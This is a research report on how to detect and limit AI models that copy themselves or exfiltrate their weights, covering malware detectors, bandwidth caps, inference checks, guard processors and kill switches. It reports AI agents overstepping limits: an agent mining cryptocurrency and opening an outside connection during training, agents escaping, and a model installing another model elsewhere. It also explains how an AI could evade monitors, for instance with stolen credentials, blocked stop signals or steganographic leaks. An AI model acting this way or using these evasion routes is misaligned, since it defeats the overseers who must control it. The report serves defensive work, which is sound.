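Malware detectors face a similar problem when they try to infer a program's purpose from the processor's activity. In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) concluded that this method does not reliably detect malware. They ran 962 harmless and 962 malicious programs on ordinary computers and tested their classifiers on programs they had not been trained on. More than 20% of the alarms were false. They calculated that such a detector would wrongly flag 264 programs on a fresh installation of Windows 7. They also inserted ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for money, into the text editor Notepad++, and all their classifiers missed the combination, even after training on both parts separately.

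Ransomware and privacy software both encrypt files. They differ in who holds the key, which processor counters don't record. The same problem applies to replication, because the counters also don't record whether anyone approved a new copy of a model.

More recent work has not solved the problem. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues compared 144 detector configurations in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026, first presented in 2024). Several classifiers reached about 80% accuracy with 16 counters, but Intel processors can read only four at once and AMD processors six. With two counters, the same classifiers reached 71% to 77%. The paper also describes an earlier detector that learned a system's normal behaviour but raised false alarms about harmless software that did a lot of computing. Software that runs a large language model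 also does a lot of computing.

A detector can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in these malware detectors. The worst single fault in one detector cut the share of malware it caught from 97% to 37%. Other faults caused so many false alarms that operators might stop trusting the detector and switch it off.

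Results for cryptomining are better. *CryptoGuard* (2025) detects miners from the requests that programs make to the operating system, and reports about 98% on its detection measure. Its performance held up when miners slowed down to avoid attention, while methods based on processor use became less reliable. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), an earlier study that used performance counters, predicted that miners could hide by slowing down, though they would earn less. The stacked-controller paper found that a stand-in for a mining program running on a GPU left a recognisable mismatch between the chip's reported utilisation and its fixed clock speed.

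Abuse occurs on AI model platforms. The security study *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found mining code in 43 applications, 42 of them on Hugging Face. The other, on the platform Replicate, was presented as a tool for enlarging images but contained a miner configured for A100 GPUs.

Mining is easier to detect than replication, though. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to mine cryptocurrency on a server meant for AI, so mining there is nearly always abuse. A replicated AI would run inference, which is the ordinary work of many of these servers. At best, a replication detector would probably do about as well as the mining detectors, and quite possibly it would do much worse.

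### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One AI agent has mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of the agent, a model called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled mining.

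The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time. Staff compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and logs of the agent's actions, and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency and, in one case, opened a connection to an outside machine that could have allowed remote access past the firewall, though its tasks required neither.

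Network security equipment raised the alarm, and the agent's logs revealed the cause. The paper says the first sign did not come from the training curves, and it mentions no warning from GPU readings, which isn't surprising because the GPUs were supposed to be busy. Neither the mining nor the connection was replication. A real copy running on somebody else's machine would be harder to trace in one respect, because its developer would have no logs of its actions to compare with the firewall's.

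### Why most alarms would be false

In Zhou and colleagues' test, half the programs were malicious. Replicating machines would be far rarer, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose that one machine in a million is running an unauthorised copy. A detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of machines with such a copy, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The calculation is:

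- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- false alarms: 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. If every alarm stopped a machine automatically, the operator would shut down about a thousand legitimate servers for each copy it caught.

Both assumed error rates are also optimistic. At the 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for the easier task of detecting training, the detector would raise about 30,600 false alarms. These totals are for a single check of each machine. A detector that checked every hour, with new errors each time, would raise 24,000 false alarms a day even at the 0.1% rate. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce that number, but the detector would also miss more copies.

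Requiring two or more signals to agree can greatly reduce false positives if the signals' errors are independent. In the table, each signal is assumed to have 99% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Alarm requires | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent signals | 0.98 | 1 | About 50% |
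| Three independent signals | 0.97 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Two signals, when half the false alarms on the first also trigger the second | 0.98 | 500 | 0.2% |

The last row is probably closer to reality. When an engineer sets up a new model server, a large download arrives, accelerator memory fills and power draw rises. Three separate instruments could record these events accurately and still produce the same false alarm, because the events have one harmless cause. Adding more sensors of this kind would do little to prevent such false alarms.

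A record of approved deployments would add a different kind of evidence. If 99.9% of legitimate new model servers had a matching approval, checking the record would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about one. Data centres could start from the job records they already keep. But an agent that stole an administrator's credentials could approve its own copy, and one that rented a server would have a valid billing record.

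Operators could also use the detector only when they already have good reason to suspect a copy. Suppose an intrusion has narrowed the search to 1,000 machines, ten of which are running copies. The detector, almost useless across a million machines, would now flag about ten machines running copies and one doing ordinary work. Someone would first have to notice the intrusion, and the detector would have to rely on readings that the intruder could not forge.

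## Can limits on network traffic stop a model from copying itself?

A limit on outgoing traffic makes transferring a model's weights so slow that people have time to notice and intervene, and it does not have to recognise replication to do this. Weights suit this defence because they are very large files, while the text a model normally sends out is small. A good limit could protect weights that are still inside one guarded site, but it would not stop the copying of models that anyone can download, or agent spawning, which moves no weights.

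### How long the weights take to leave

The shortest possible transfer time depends on the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the number of bits that store each one, and the speed of the connection:

transfer time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 432 billion bits of weights, or 54 gigabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 432 seconds.

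| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 5 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits each | 3.9 GB | 31 seconds | 8.6 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits each | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |

The compressed rows rely on a result from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, and it lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a test of general knowledge. They did not run this test on models as large as those in the table, though they found signs that larger models compress better. A model compressed this far also needs repair before it works, which they did by training theirs on a billion tokens.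 A self-copying AI would have to do this training on the new machine. If anyone is watching that machine, accelerator readings reveal training much more reliably than inference.

A slower transfer gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they have a probability *p* of noticing it each day, a transfer lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. At an assumed 5% a day, a 93-day transfer would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time, and a 13-day transfer about half the time.

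For comparison, the response to the OpenAI incident of July 2026 took about 15 days, from the agents' escape to the shutdown of that model family's workloads. If the agents had been sending out a trillion-parameter model all that time, a cap of one megabit per second would have let through about 160 GB, which is a sixth of the uncompressed weights but more than the whole compressed version.

### How low can the cap go?

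A provider can't set the cap below what its customers need, and a large provider sends out so many answers that they add up to a lot of data, even though each one is small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose provider sends out about a terabyte a day. If the cap were set at that level, about 93 megabits per second, an intruder who took over the whole channel could steal the model in a day. Customers would notice that their answers had stopped arriving, so a quiet theft would take longer.

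*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests shrinking the legitimate traffic. The provider keeps copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the guarded site. The site then has to send out only corrections to the weaker model's predictions, instead of the strong model's full answers. The proposal estimates about a 25% chance that this would cheaply prevent theft by any attacker who did not get past the site's physical security, and a 60% chance that it would be at least a useful line of defence.

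Later measurements support the claim about compression. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. For mathematics problems, they reached 3–4% by having the model first rewrite its answers more briefly. In their most extreme method, a small model generates ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt and a large model answers them, so only ten bits of answers cross the boundary. On the harder benchmarks, this fixed 7–38% of the problems that the small model had failed and a larger one could solve, which is too unreliable for most services.

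Compressing the provider's output tenfold would cut it from a terabyte a day to 100 GB, and stealing the weights would take ten days instead of one. But an intruder could shrink the weights sevenfold by compressing them from 8 bits per parameter to 1.15, which would bring the theft back to about a day and a half. A cap alone would therefore delay the theft by days if the model serves the public at this scale. The delay could be much longer if a company uses the model only internally, because most of the output never has to leave the site.

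The cap also has to apply to the site's total outgoing traffic. If each of 10,000 servers could send one megabit per second, together they could send a terabyte in 13 minutes.

### Caps in use, and who enforces them

Anthropic has deployed a version of this defence. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, including "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth out of the computing environments that hold the model's weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The report gives no figure for the limits. It mentions that imposing them had the side benefit of requiring the company to learn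 how data was leaving its systems.

Anthropic did not design these measures to stop states that target it specifically or "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. A self-copying AI working as an agent on those systems would resemble such an insider more than the outside criminals Anthropic had in mind.

The limit should be built into equipment that an AI in control of the servers can't reach. Redwood Research proposes splitting the light in the site's fibre-optic cables and sending it to several independent monitors, some of them manufactured in unusual ways in case ordinary hardware contains a backdoor. The monitors would have no internet connection, and staff would read them from an attached display. They only have to measure the volume of data, which encryption would not hide. Because these monitors can raise an alarm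 but can't block traffic, Redwood also proposes outgoing cables that are physically incapable of carrying data quickly.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, includes a similar limit. Machines with direct access to the weights sit in a "weight enclave" inside a network that has no outside connections. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if the other defences fail. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

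The bandwidth limit mainly makes training harder. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and staff have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training a model across several sites may become infeasible, because the sites must constantly exchange updates. They also count self-exfiltrating AI models as an insider threat, but the draft standard has no measures specific to them because the defences against states largely cover them too. That is reasonable for the bandwidth limit, which slows a spy and an AI equally, but less so for staff vetting.

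### Checking that an answer is really an answer

An intruder who can't send a large file might hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. A cap would slow this down but not detect it. The 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues proposes a check that works as follows:

1. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number generator picks one. The generator starts from a number called the seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always give the same answer.
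2. The provider logs the prompt, the answer and the seed.
3. A separate, trusted server picks logged answers at random and compares each token with the one that the seed should have produced. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, which costs much less than writing it again.
4. Security staff investigate when the differences exceed a set threshold.

Untampered answers also differ slightly from the rerun, because accelerators round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. The check therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced, which leaves some room to hide data. If the checker would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Adding these amounts across all positions gives an upper limit on how much data can leak, whatever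 method is used to hide it.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was below 0.5% of the information that the answers could otherwise carry. This would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. In the example of a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of daily traffic, the theft would take over 200 days instead of one.

False alarms are a bigger problem than this result suggests. The 2025 paper gives the false-positive rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even at 0.01% per token, 250 answers of about 280 tokens each would produce about seven false positives. The paper lets each provider decide how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a simple version of the check that raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It raised alarms on nearly every harmless stream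 of 250 answers and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine them by keeping a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer, their monitor multiplies the score by:

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ, which is chosen using only earlier answers, sets how strongly the score reacts to each new answer. Honest traffic does not raise the score on average, so the chance that the score ever reaches the alarm level of 200 on honest traffic is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each for mismatches that are harder to explain by rounding than the last. After allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%,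 as long as the traffic resembles the traffic used to set up the monitor.

In tests on four models, this monitor raised no false alarms. It detected every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, and the monitor missed several of these attacks. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed to detect any of them within 250 answers, including one that leaked 0.03 bits per token.

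At that rate, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens. A provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, would need almost three years to produce that many. But a 256-bit cryptographic key would fit into about 30 answers. The check therefore protects weights much better than it protects the passwords and keys that could help an agent reach other machines.

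The check could also miss a model copying itself. It detects an intruder who has tampered with the software that serves the model, but if the model wrote parts of its weights into its answers, the rerun would produce the same tokens and the answers would pass. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. A model can't normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the files might be able to. The check also relies on nothing leaving the site except answers to logged requests. An agent that could open an ordinary connection to the outside could send the weights that way, without hiding them in its answers.

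### Limits on which chips may talk to each other

Other proposals restrict the connections between accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs meant to stop unauthorised groups from assembling large training clusters. In the "fixed set" design, the manufacturer joins a group of chips into a pod. The chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the pod, and they disable themselves if they detect an extra chip or altered firmware. In the other design, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. An authority such as a regulator sets how many other chips each chip may exchange data with, and can change the limit later.

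Neither design would do much against replication as it stands. A copy needs so few accelerators that it could probably run inside one pod. The weights also normally travel through the host processor and the network card, which a limit on direct links between accelerators does not affect. O'Gara and colleagues point out that cheating developers could connect pods by the same route, although this would slow their training, which sends data between pods constantly. The delay would hardly matter for replication because the weights only have to be sent once per copy.

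An allow-list would be more useful if it also covered the server's network connections. The server would then exchange data only with machines on the list, so a newly hacked machine elsewhere could not receive the weights directly. An intruder could still relay the weights through an approved machine that had other connections. A guard processor beside each chip could partly close this gap by encrypting the data that leaves the chip.

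The fixed set would burden ordinary users. Frontier training needs fast connections among many thousands of chips, so the pod would have to be as large as the training run. A finished model is easier to serve from a pod, but accelerators in large clusters regularly fail, and O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips as an unsolved problem. If the outside connection ran at one megabit per second in both directions, loading a new one-terabyte model would take three months, so the incoming connection would have to be much faster than the outgoing one. The adjustable design is more flexible, but an attacker could try to forge the command that raises the limit.

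### What a traffic limit can't reach

Traffic limits are most useful for models whose developers keep the weights private, which include the strongest ones. But the limits stop helping once one copy escapes, because later copies would be sent from machines without limits. Copying a 27-billion-parameter model takes only seven minutes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

A cap on network traffic across a site's outer boundary does not stop a model from spreading between servers inside the site. Redwood Research concedes that intruders could run a model on those servers without supervision instead of stealing it. An unsupervised model inside the site is less dangerous than one that has escaped, because the operator still owns every machine it runs on and can turn them all off.

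Open-weight models don't have to leave a guarded site to copy themselves, because a new machine can download them, as happened in some of Palisade's runs. Traffic limits also do little to protect companies that adapt an open model, since they often store their changes in a separate file much smaller than the model. At one megabit per second, sending out a 200-megabyte file would take 27 minutes.

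Spawning an agent needs even less data. Ten kilobytes of instructions for a new agent would pass through the same connection in under a tenth of a second, and any cap low enough to stop this would also stop the model's normal answers. Allowing traffic only to approved destinations, as in the worm researchers' laboratory, would be more effective, but an agent whose job is to use the internet can't work under such a rule.

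## How would a guard processor beside the chip check rules?

A guard processor would sit between an accelerator and everything connected to it, and pass data on only when a job followed a set of rules. Network limits can restrict how much data leaves a site and where it goes, but a guard processor could also check which model the accelerator is about to run.

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. AI safety researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the concept, and a three-part report from April 2025 developed it for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The report is mostly about agreements between states on how they train and use AI. Its third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), mentions autonomous replication as a dangerous ability that tests might show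 a model lacks. It doesn't propose a rule against replication, so the rules below are adaptations.

### The three parts

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the guarantee processor as a small general-purpose computer with its own clock, a source of random numbers and encryption hardware. Its design should be simple and open enough for outsiders to inspect. It can be much weaker than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

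The guarantee processor controls the accelerator through an interlock on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. This lets the guarantee processor read, encrypt or withhold them. It doesn't have to rely on what the accelerator or the host reports, which avoids the problem of forged counters.

A sealed enclosure protects both chips from physical tampering. It might contain a wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs for an inspector to find, while a tamper-responsive one erases secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. It has to allow for broken parts too, since large training runs can be interrupted often. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 accelerators, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Petrie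 and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. A weaker enclosure might be enough against an AI system that has only network access.

The fastest way to add an interlock may be to replace the server's network card. Amazon already uses its own cards to keep its cloud customers' virtual machines apart. But in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, a guard on the cards that connect accelerators in different racks might never detect a copied model arriving, because internet traffic and stored weights travel over a separate network. The guard would have to cover that network too, or inspect the accelerator's memory, which network cards can read directly.

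### One job from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to run a model on accelerators in two servers, all with guarantee processors. Putting the parts of the design together gives roughly this sequence:

1. The company submits a list of the devices that will exchange data. Each guarantee processor finds the devices it has to send data to.
2. It asks an outside authority for permission to contact them. The authority returns a signed approval, the devices' public encryption keys and any limits on bandwidth or time. In a decentralised version, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in a local table instead.
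3. Each guarantee processor creates a key for the session and sends it, encrypted, to the approved devices. Machines that are not on the list can't read the data.
4. The company sends the weights and the program. The interlock holds them while the guarantee processor checks them against its rules.
5. If they pass, the interlock releases them to the accelerator, and the guarantee processor can sign a record of what ran.
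6. If they fail, the interlock withholds them. The accelerator is undamaged, and the company can submit a corrected job.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the guarantee processor could also refuse a job already under way by blocking the accelerator's outside communications or restricting its power.

### Working out what the job is

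The check in step 4 is the hardest part because the guarantee processor receives only numbers and instructions and must infer their purpose. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to do so.

The simplest method is to keep a log for later audit. The guarantee processor takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each, a short code that changes if any part of the snapshot changes. In an audit, the developer provides the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each state led to the next. The snapshots must match the hashes. An audit takes skilled engineers a lot of time and may reveal trade secrets. It would also come too late to stop a copy, though the logs could help investigators trace where one had run.

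The guarantee processor could instead scan workloads automatically, using signs such as power draw, memory use and communication patterns. Developers would not have to modify their workloads, but the method shares the weaknesses of other workload classifiers, and an adversary could keep altering a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the classifier secret and running improved versions on old logs to find past violations. The risk of discovery months later might deter a company, but it would probably do less to deter an AI that could have spread to many other machines by then.

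With a declared computation graph, the developer tells the guarantee processor which mathematical operations make up the job and how data moves between them. The guarantee processor recalculates a random sample of the results to check the declaration. Developers can declare everything in advance only if the steps do not depend on the data. For mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, they would have to declare the operations as they happen. Petrie and Aarne consider this version the most important one to develop because it is harder to fool than scanning and more private than an audit, but it needs a lot of research. The log of a large training run could also become very large. They estimate 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 of them. At that rate, a copied model running on two accelerators would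 produce only 20 kilobytes a second.

The fourth way is to make the hardware accessible only through an approved software framework that has no functions for forbidden jobs. Developers would have to adapt their work to the framework, and a framework based on existing tools could inherit those tools' security flaws. But the restrictions matter less for inference than for research, because a server that only runs listed models needs few functions. An agent that broke into such a server would have no command for loading a different model unless it found a flaw in the framework. This looks like the most practical of the four ways to prevent replication.

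### Counting operations across accelerators

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the total number of operations used to train a model. A single running total fails when accelerators pass data back and forth, because it can count the same operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the true number is 3,000.

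Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every accelerator that has contributed:

1. The accelerators restart, which clears their memory, and each interlock starts its own count at zero.
2. Before an interlock sends data, it sends its full list of counts.
3. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are missing from its own list. For those already on the list, it keeps the higher count.
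4. The sum of the list is the number of operations that could have contributed to the result.

In the example, A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could try to hide earlier work by presenting its results as new data from outside. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for outside data, or the system could accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, a developer who restarted repeatedly to reach 10²⁷ would need at least 30 months.

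A copy that only runs inference would never come near this limit of 10²⁶ operations. A model with 27 billion parameters that writes 100 tokens a second performs about 5.4 trillion operations a second, so it would take almost 600,000 years to reach the limit. The record-keeping could be more useful against replication than the limit. Petrie and colleagues propose that devices log what they send to one another, so that an owner could show that a model's weights had gone only to particular devices. Investigators could use the same logs to find copies, as long as the weights had stayed on devices of this kind.

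### Which rules could stop a copy?

The table lists five rules that a guarantee processor might enforce. The first needs a guarantee processor only on the machine that holds the weights. The other four assume that the machine receiving the copy has one.

| Rule | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Let weights leave only in encrypted form, for named devices | A private model moving to an outside machine | Models that anyone can download; copies between the named devices |
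| Run only approved weights | A stolen, altered or unknown model | An approved model that copies itself |
| Refuse undeclared clusters | A copy that links accelerators without permission | A copy on one device or inside an approved cluster |
| Require fresh approval for each deployment | An extra copy, even of an approved model | A copy approved with stolen credentials; an existing deployment put to a new use |
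| Cap the number of running agents | Growth beyond the cap | Any copy with a valid permit |

The first rule would create what Aarne and Petrie call a "logical wall" around trusted devices. It could protect private models well, but an attacker who compromised a single device inside the wall could extract the weights.

To enforce the second rule, the guarantee processor could hash the weights as they load and check the hash against a signed list of approved models. A list of banned models would be much weaker, because changing a single number in the weights would produce a new hash. With an approved list, however, developers would need a new entry every time they adjusted or compressed a model. The guarantee processor would also have to recognise when data being loaded are model weights, or an agent could load a model disguised as data for a scientific simulation. An approved framework would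 make a model much harder to disguise.

Refusing unknown clusters would do little by itself, because a copy needs few accelerators. Petrie and colleagues suggest that sufficiently small clusters with slow outside connections could always run any program. They want to limit the power of whoever sets the rules, and they argue that malicious users could get that much computing elsewhere. The exemption makes sense for rules about training, but it might cover the kind of machine that a self-copying AI needs.

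Requiring fresh approval for each new copy of a model looks like the most useful rule because it supplies the record of permission that detectors lack. It would apply even when a model that is allowed to run copies itself. However, busy services constantly start and stop copies as demand changes, so their operators would probably want approvals in bulk, and an agent inside the system could then use any spare ones. Each approval should therefore name a device and an expiry time, and the signing keys should be kept where the agent can't reach them.

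In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) suggests that the world could cap the number of permits for running advanced agents, for example at 50,000, and that people could trade them like taxi medallions. The cap would limit how far a self-copying AI could spread, but an AI with money might be able to buy permits.

None of these rules restricts what an approved model does with its answers. When Claude installed Qwen on another machine in Palisade's experiments, a guarantee processor beside Claude's accelerators would have detected only an approved model answering requests. A guarantee processor on the target machine could have blocked Qwen only if Qwen was not approved, and a popular open model probably would be approved. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if a model searches a computer system for weaknesses, the chip can't detect whether someone plans to repair them or exploit them. The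 attack on Hugging Face could also have complied with all five rules, since the agents' models were apparently running where OpenAI had put them.

It might help to require developers to use a certain amount of computing power to supervise each deployed model, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. The guarantee processor could confirm that a monitoring model had run alongside the agent, but not that the monitor was good at spotting misbehaviour.

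### Changing the rules in an emergency

If a model on the approved list started to copy itself, someone would have to remove it from the list. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them, for example five out of seven. Different changes can require different numbers of signatures, and an update can change who may sign the next one.

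Owners might not install an update that restricts them, so the rules would have to expire. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example, after which the guarantee processor would block the accelerator until the rules are updated. Three months is far too slow to stop replication, since each hop from one copy to the next in Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes.

Dalrymple proposes updates perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. Updates could arrive through a data diode, a connection that physically allows data to flow only one way, so even a chip with no internet connection could receive new rules without sending any data out. If the authorised parties acted quickly, they could remove a model from the approved list before a copy completed its next hop. But people would first have to notice the problem and agree to sign the update, and OpenAI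 needed days to shut down its own models.

The expiry time also matters more than how often updates are available. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner can block any "stop" signal, since the owner controls what information reaches the device. An AI that had taken over the host could do the same and continue under the old rules until they expired. If the rules expired after ten minutes, the AI would have at most ten minutes, but an update outage longer than that would stop every chip that depended on the feed.

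Dalrymple also wants to protect owners from whoever sets the rules. The hardware should restrict computing only under publicly disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut down someone's service. An update should be able to permanently rule out certain kinds of future updates, so that authorities can make binding promises. His design would still allow an emergency stop if it were a published rule. One disadvantage is that a self-copying AI could also read the published rules.

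In a more cautious overview two months later, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged that key parts of Dalrymple's original vision were probably infeasible at first. To rule out future restrictions, engineers would need precise formal definitions of terms like "kill switch" and "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, so any mistake in it would be permanent. Petrie and colleagues also expected that early versions would need occasional physical inspections.

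Requiring many signatures protects owners from abuse, but it makes a quick response harder. If every party had to sign, any one of them could lock all the devices by refusing to renew the rules. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group extend the current rules. That group could secretly keep the old rules valid for its own chips, including a rule that still allowed the dangerous model to run.

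### Prototypes, cost and speed

The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues describes work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts. Each unit costs less than $5,000, and most of that is for the AI processor. The builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. It may be the prototype demonstrated in November 2024.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a programme costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working version for leading accelerators. Their estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the computation graph and the automated checks add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding integration. If integration is easy, deployment could follow within two to four years. They wanted systems ready by 2027, which now looks unlikely. IFP, a US think tank, published a proposal for a three-year programme of about $30 million to build a mature prototype,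 which industry would turn into a product. The proposal's author also worked on the three-part report, so its estimate is not independent.

A version that only enforced rules about replication might take less work to develop. The computation graph accounts for about 24 of the person-years, and this version could use an approved framework instead. It would still need a secure guarantee processor and an interlock that could not be bypassed.

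How much a guarantee processor would slow an accelerator down is still an open question. Petrie and Aarne estimate only the cost of encryption, assuming about 75 operations for each byte:

share of the accelerator's capacity = bytes per second × 75 ÷ operations per second

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encrypting its 128 gigabytes a second of traffic with the host and the wider network would take about 0.5% of that capacity. Encrypting the 900 gigabytes a second it can exchange with neighbouring accelerators would take about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to its own memory about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do the work instead, but they would take up space and power. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulations required it.

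These figures exclude the delay the interlock adds to each message and the time needed to check rules. The delay could matter a lot in training, where accelerators exchange data constantly. Checking a model against an approved list might add very little overhead, because it happens only when the model loads. The 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would take about a second to pass through a 128-gigabyte-per-second connection, if the guarantee processor could hash data that fast. Checking operations throughout the job would add more overhead. None of these reports measured the slowdown on a working system.

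## How could a chip be made to stop when permission lapses?

A chip can be designed to work only while it holds a current permission and to halt if nobody renews it. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. Unlike a guard processor, it doesn't inspect the chip's work. It could stop a copied model on a machine that nobody has found, but it would also stop everything else on that chip. Somebody would still have to decide which permissions to withhold.

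### The trouble with an "off" signal

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a dead-man's switch, which halts a chip unless its permission is renewed. The paper chooses this over an "off" signal because no signal can reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. An AI in control of the host could also block an "off" signal, just as it could block new rules for a guard processor. If it blocked permission renewals, the chip would halt.

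Off signals do have the advantage of speed. In a Princeton thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit that inspects data on its way to a GPU's memory. When a trusted outside monitor sends a 64-byte coded message, the circuit checks it against a secret key and a counter that rejects old messages, then disables or slows the chip if the message is valid. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or under a microsecond on a modern GPU. Forzani tested the circuit's logic on two small GPU designs and estimated that the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

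An off signal still has to get past whoever controls the host. Forzani tried hiding one in ordinary-looking sentences that only a full run of a language model could decode. But a test of how predictable the text was could detect those sentences, and the decoding program behaved differently from normal inference. An off signal therefore works best where the operator has a connection that the AI can't touch. A chip could have both kinds of switch.

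### Licences in firmware

In 2024, CNAS proposed an operating licence that would act as a dead-man's switch. A chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its licence key. CNAS suggested starting with a firmware update for exported chips, then building chips that show when someone has tampered with them, and eventually chips that resist tampering.

A few months later, Petrie (2024) worked out how the firmware version could operate in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The aim was to make smuggled chips useless and prevent unregulated training. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own number and grants a set number of clock cycles. When the chip starts, it checks for a licence that has the regulator's signature and a higher number than any it has already used. It records the new number, adds the cycles to its meter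 and counts down as it runs. At zero, it halts and checks for another licence.

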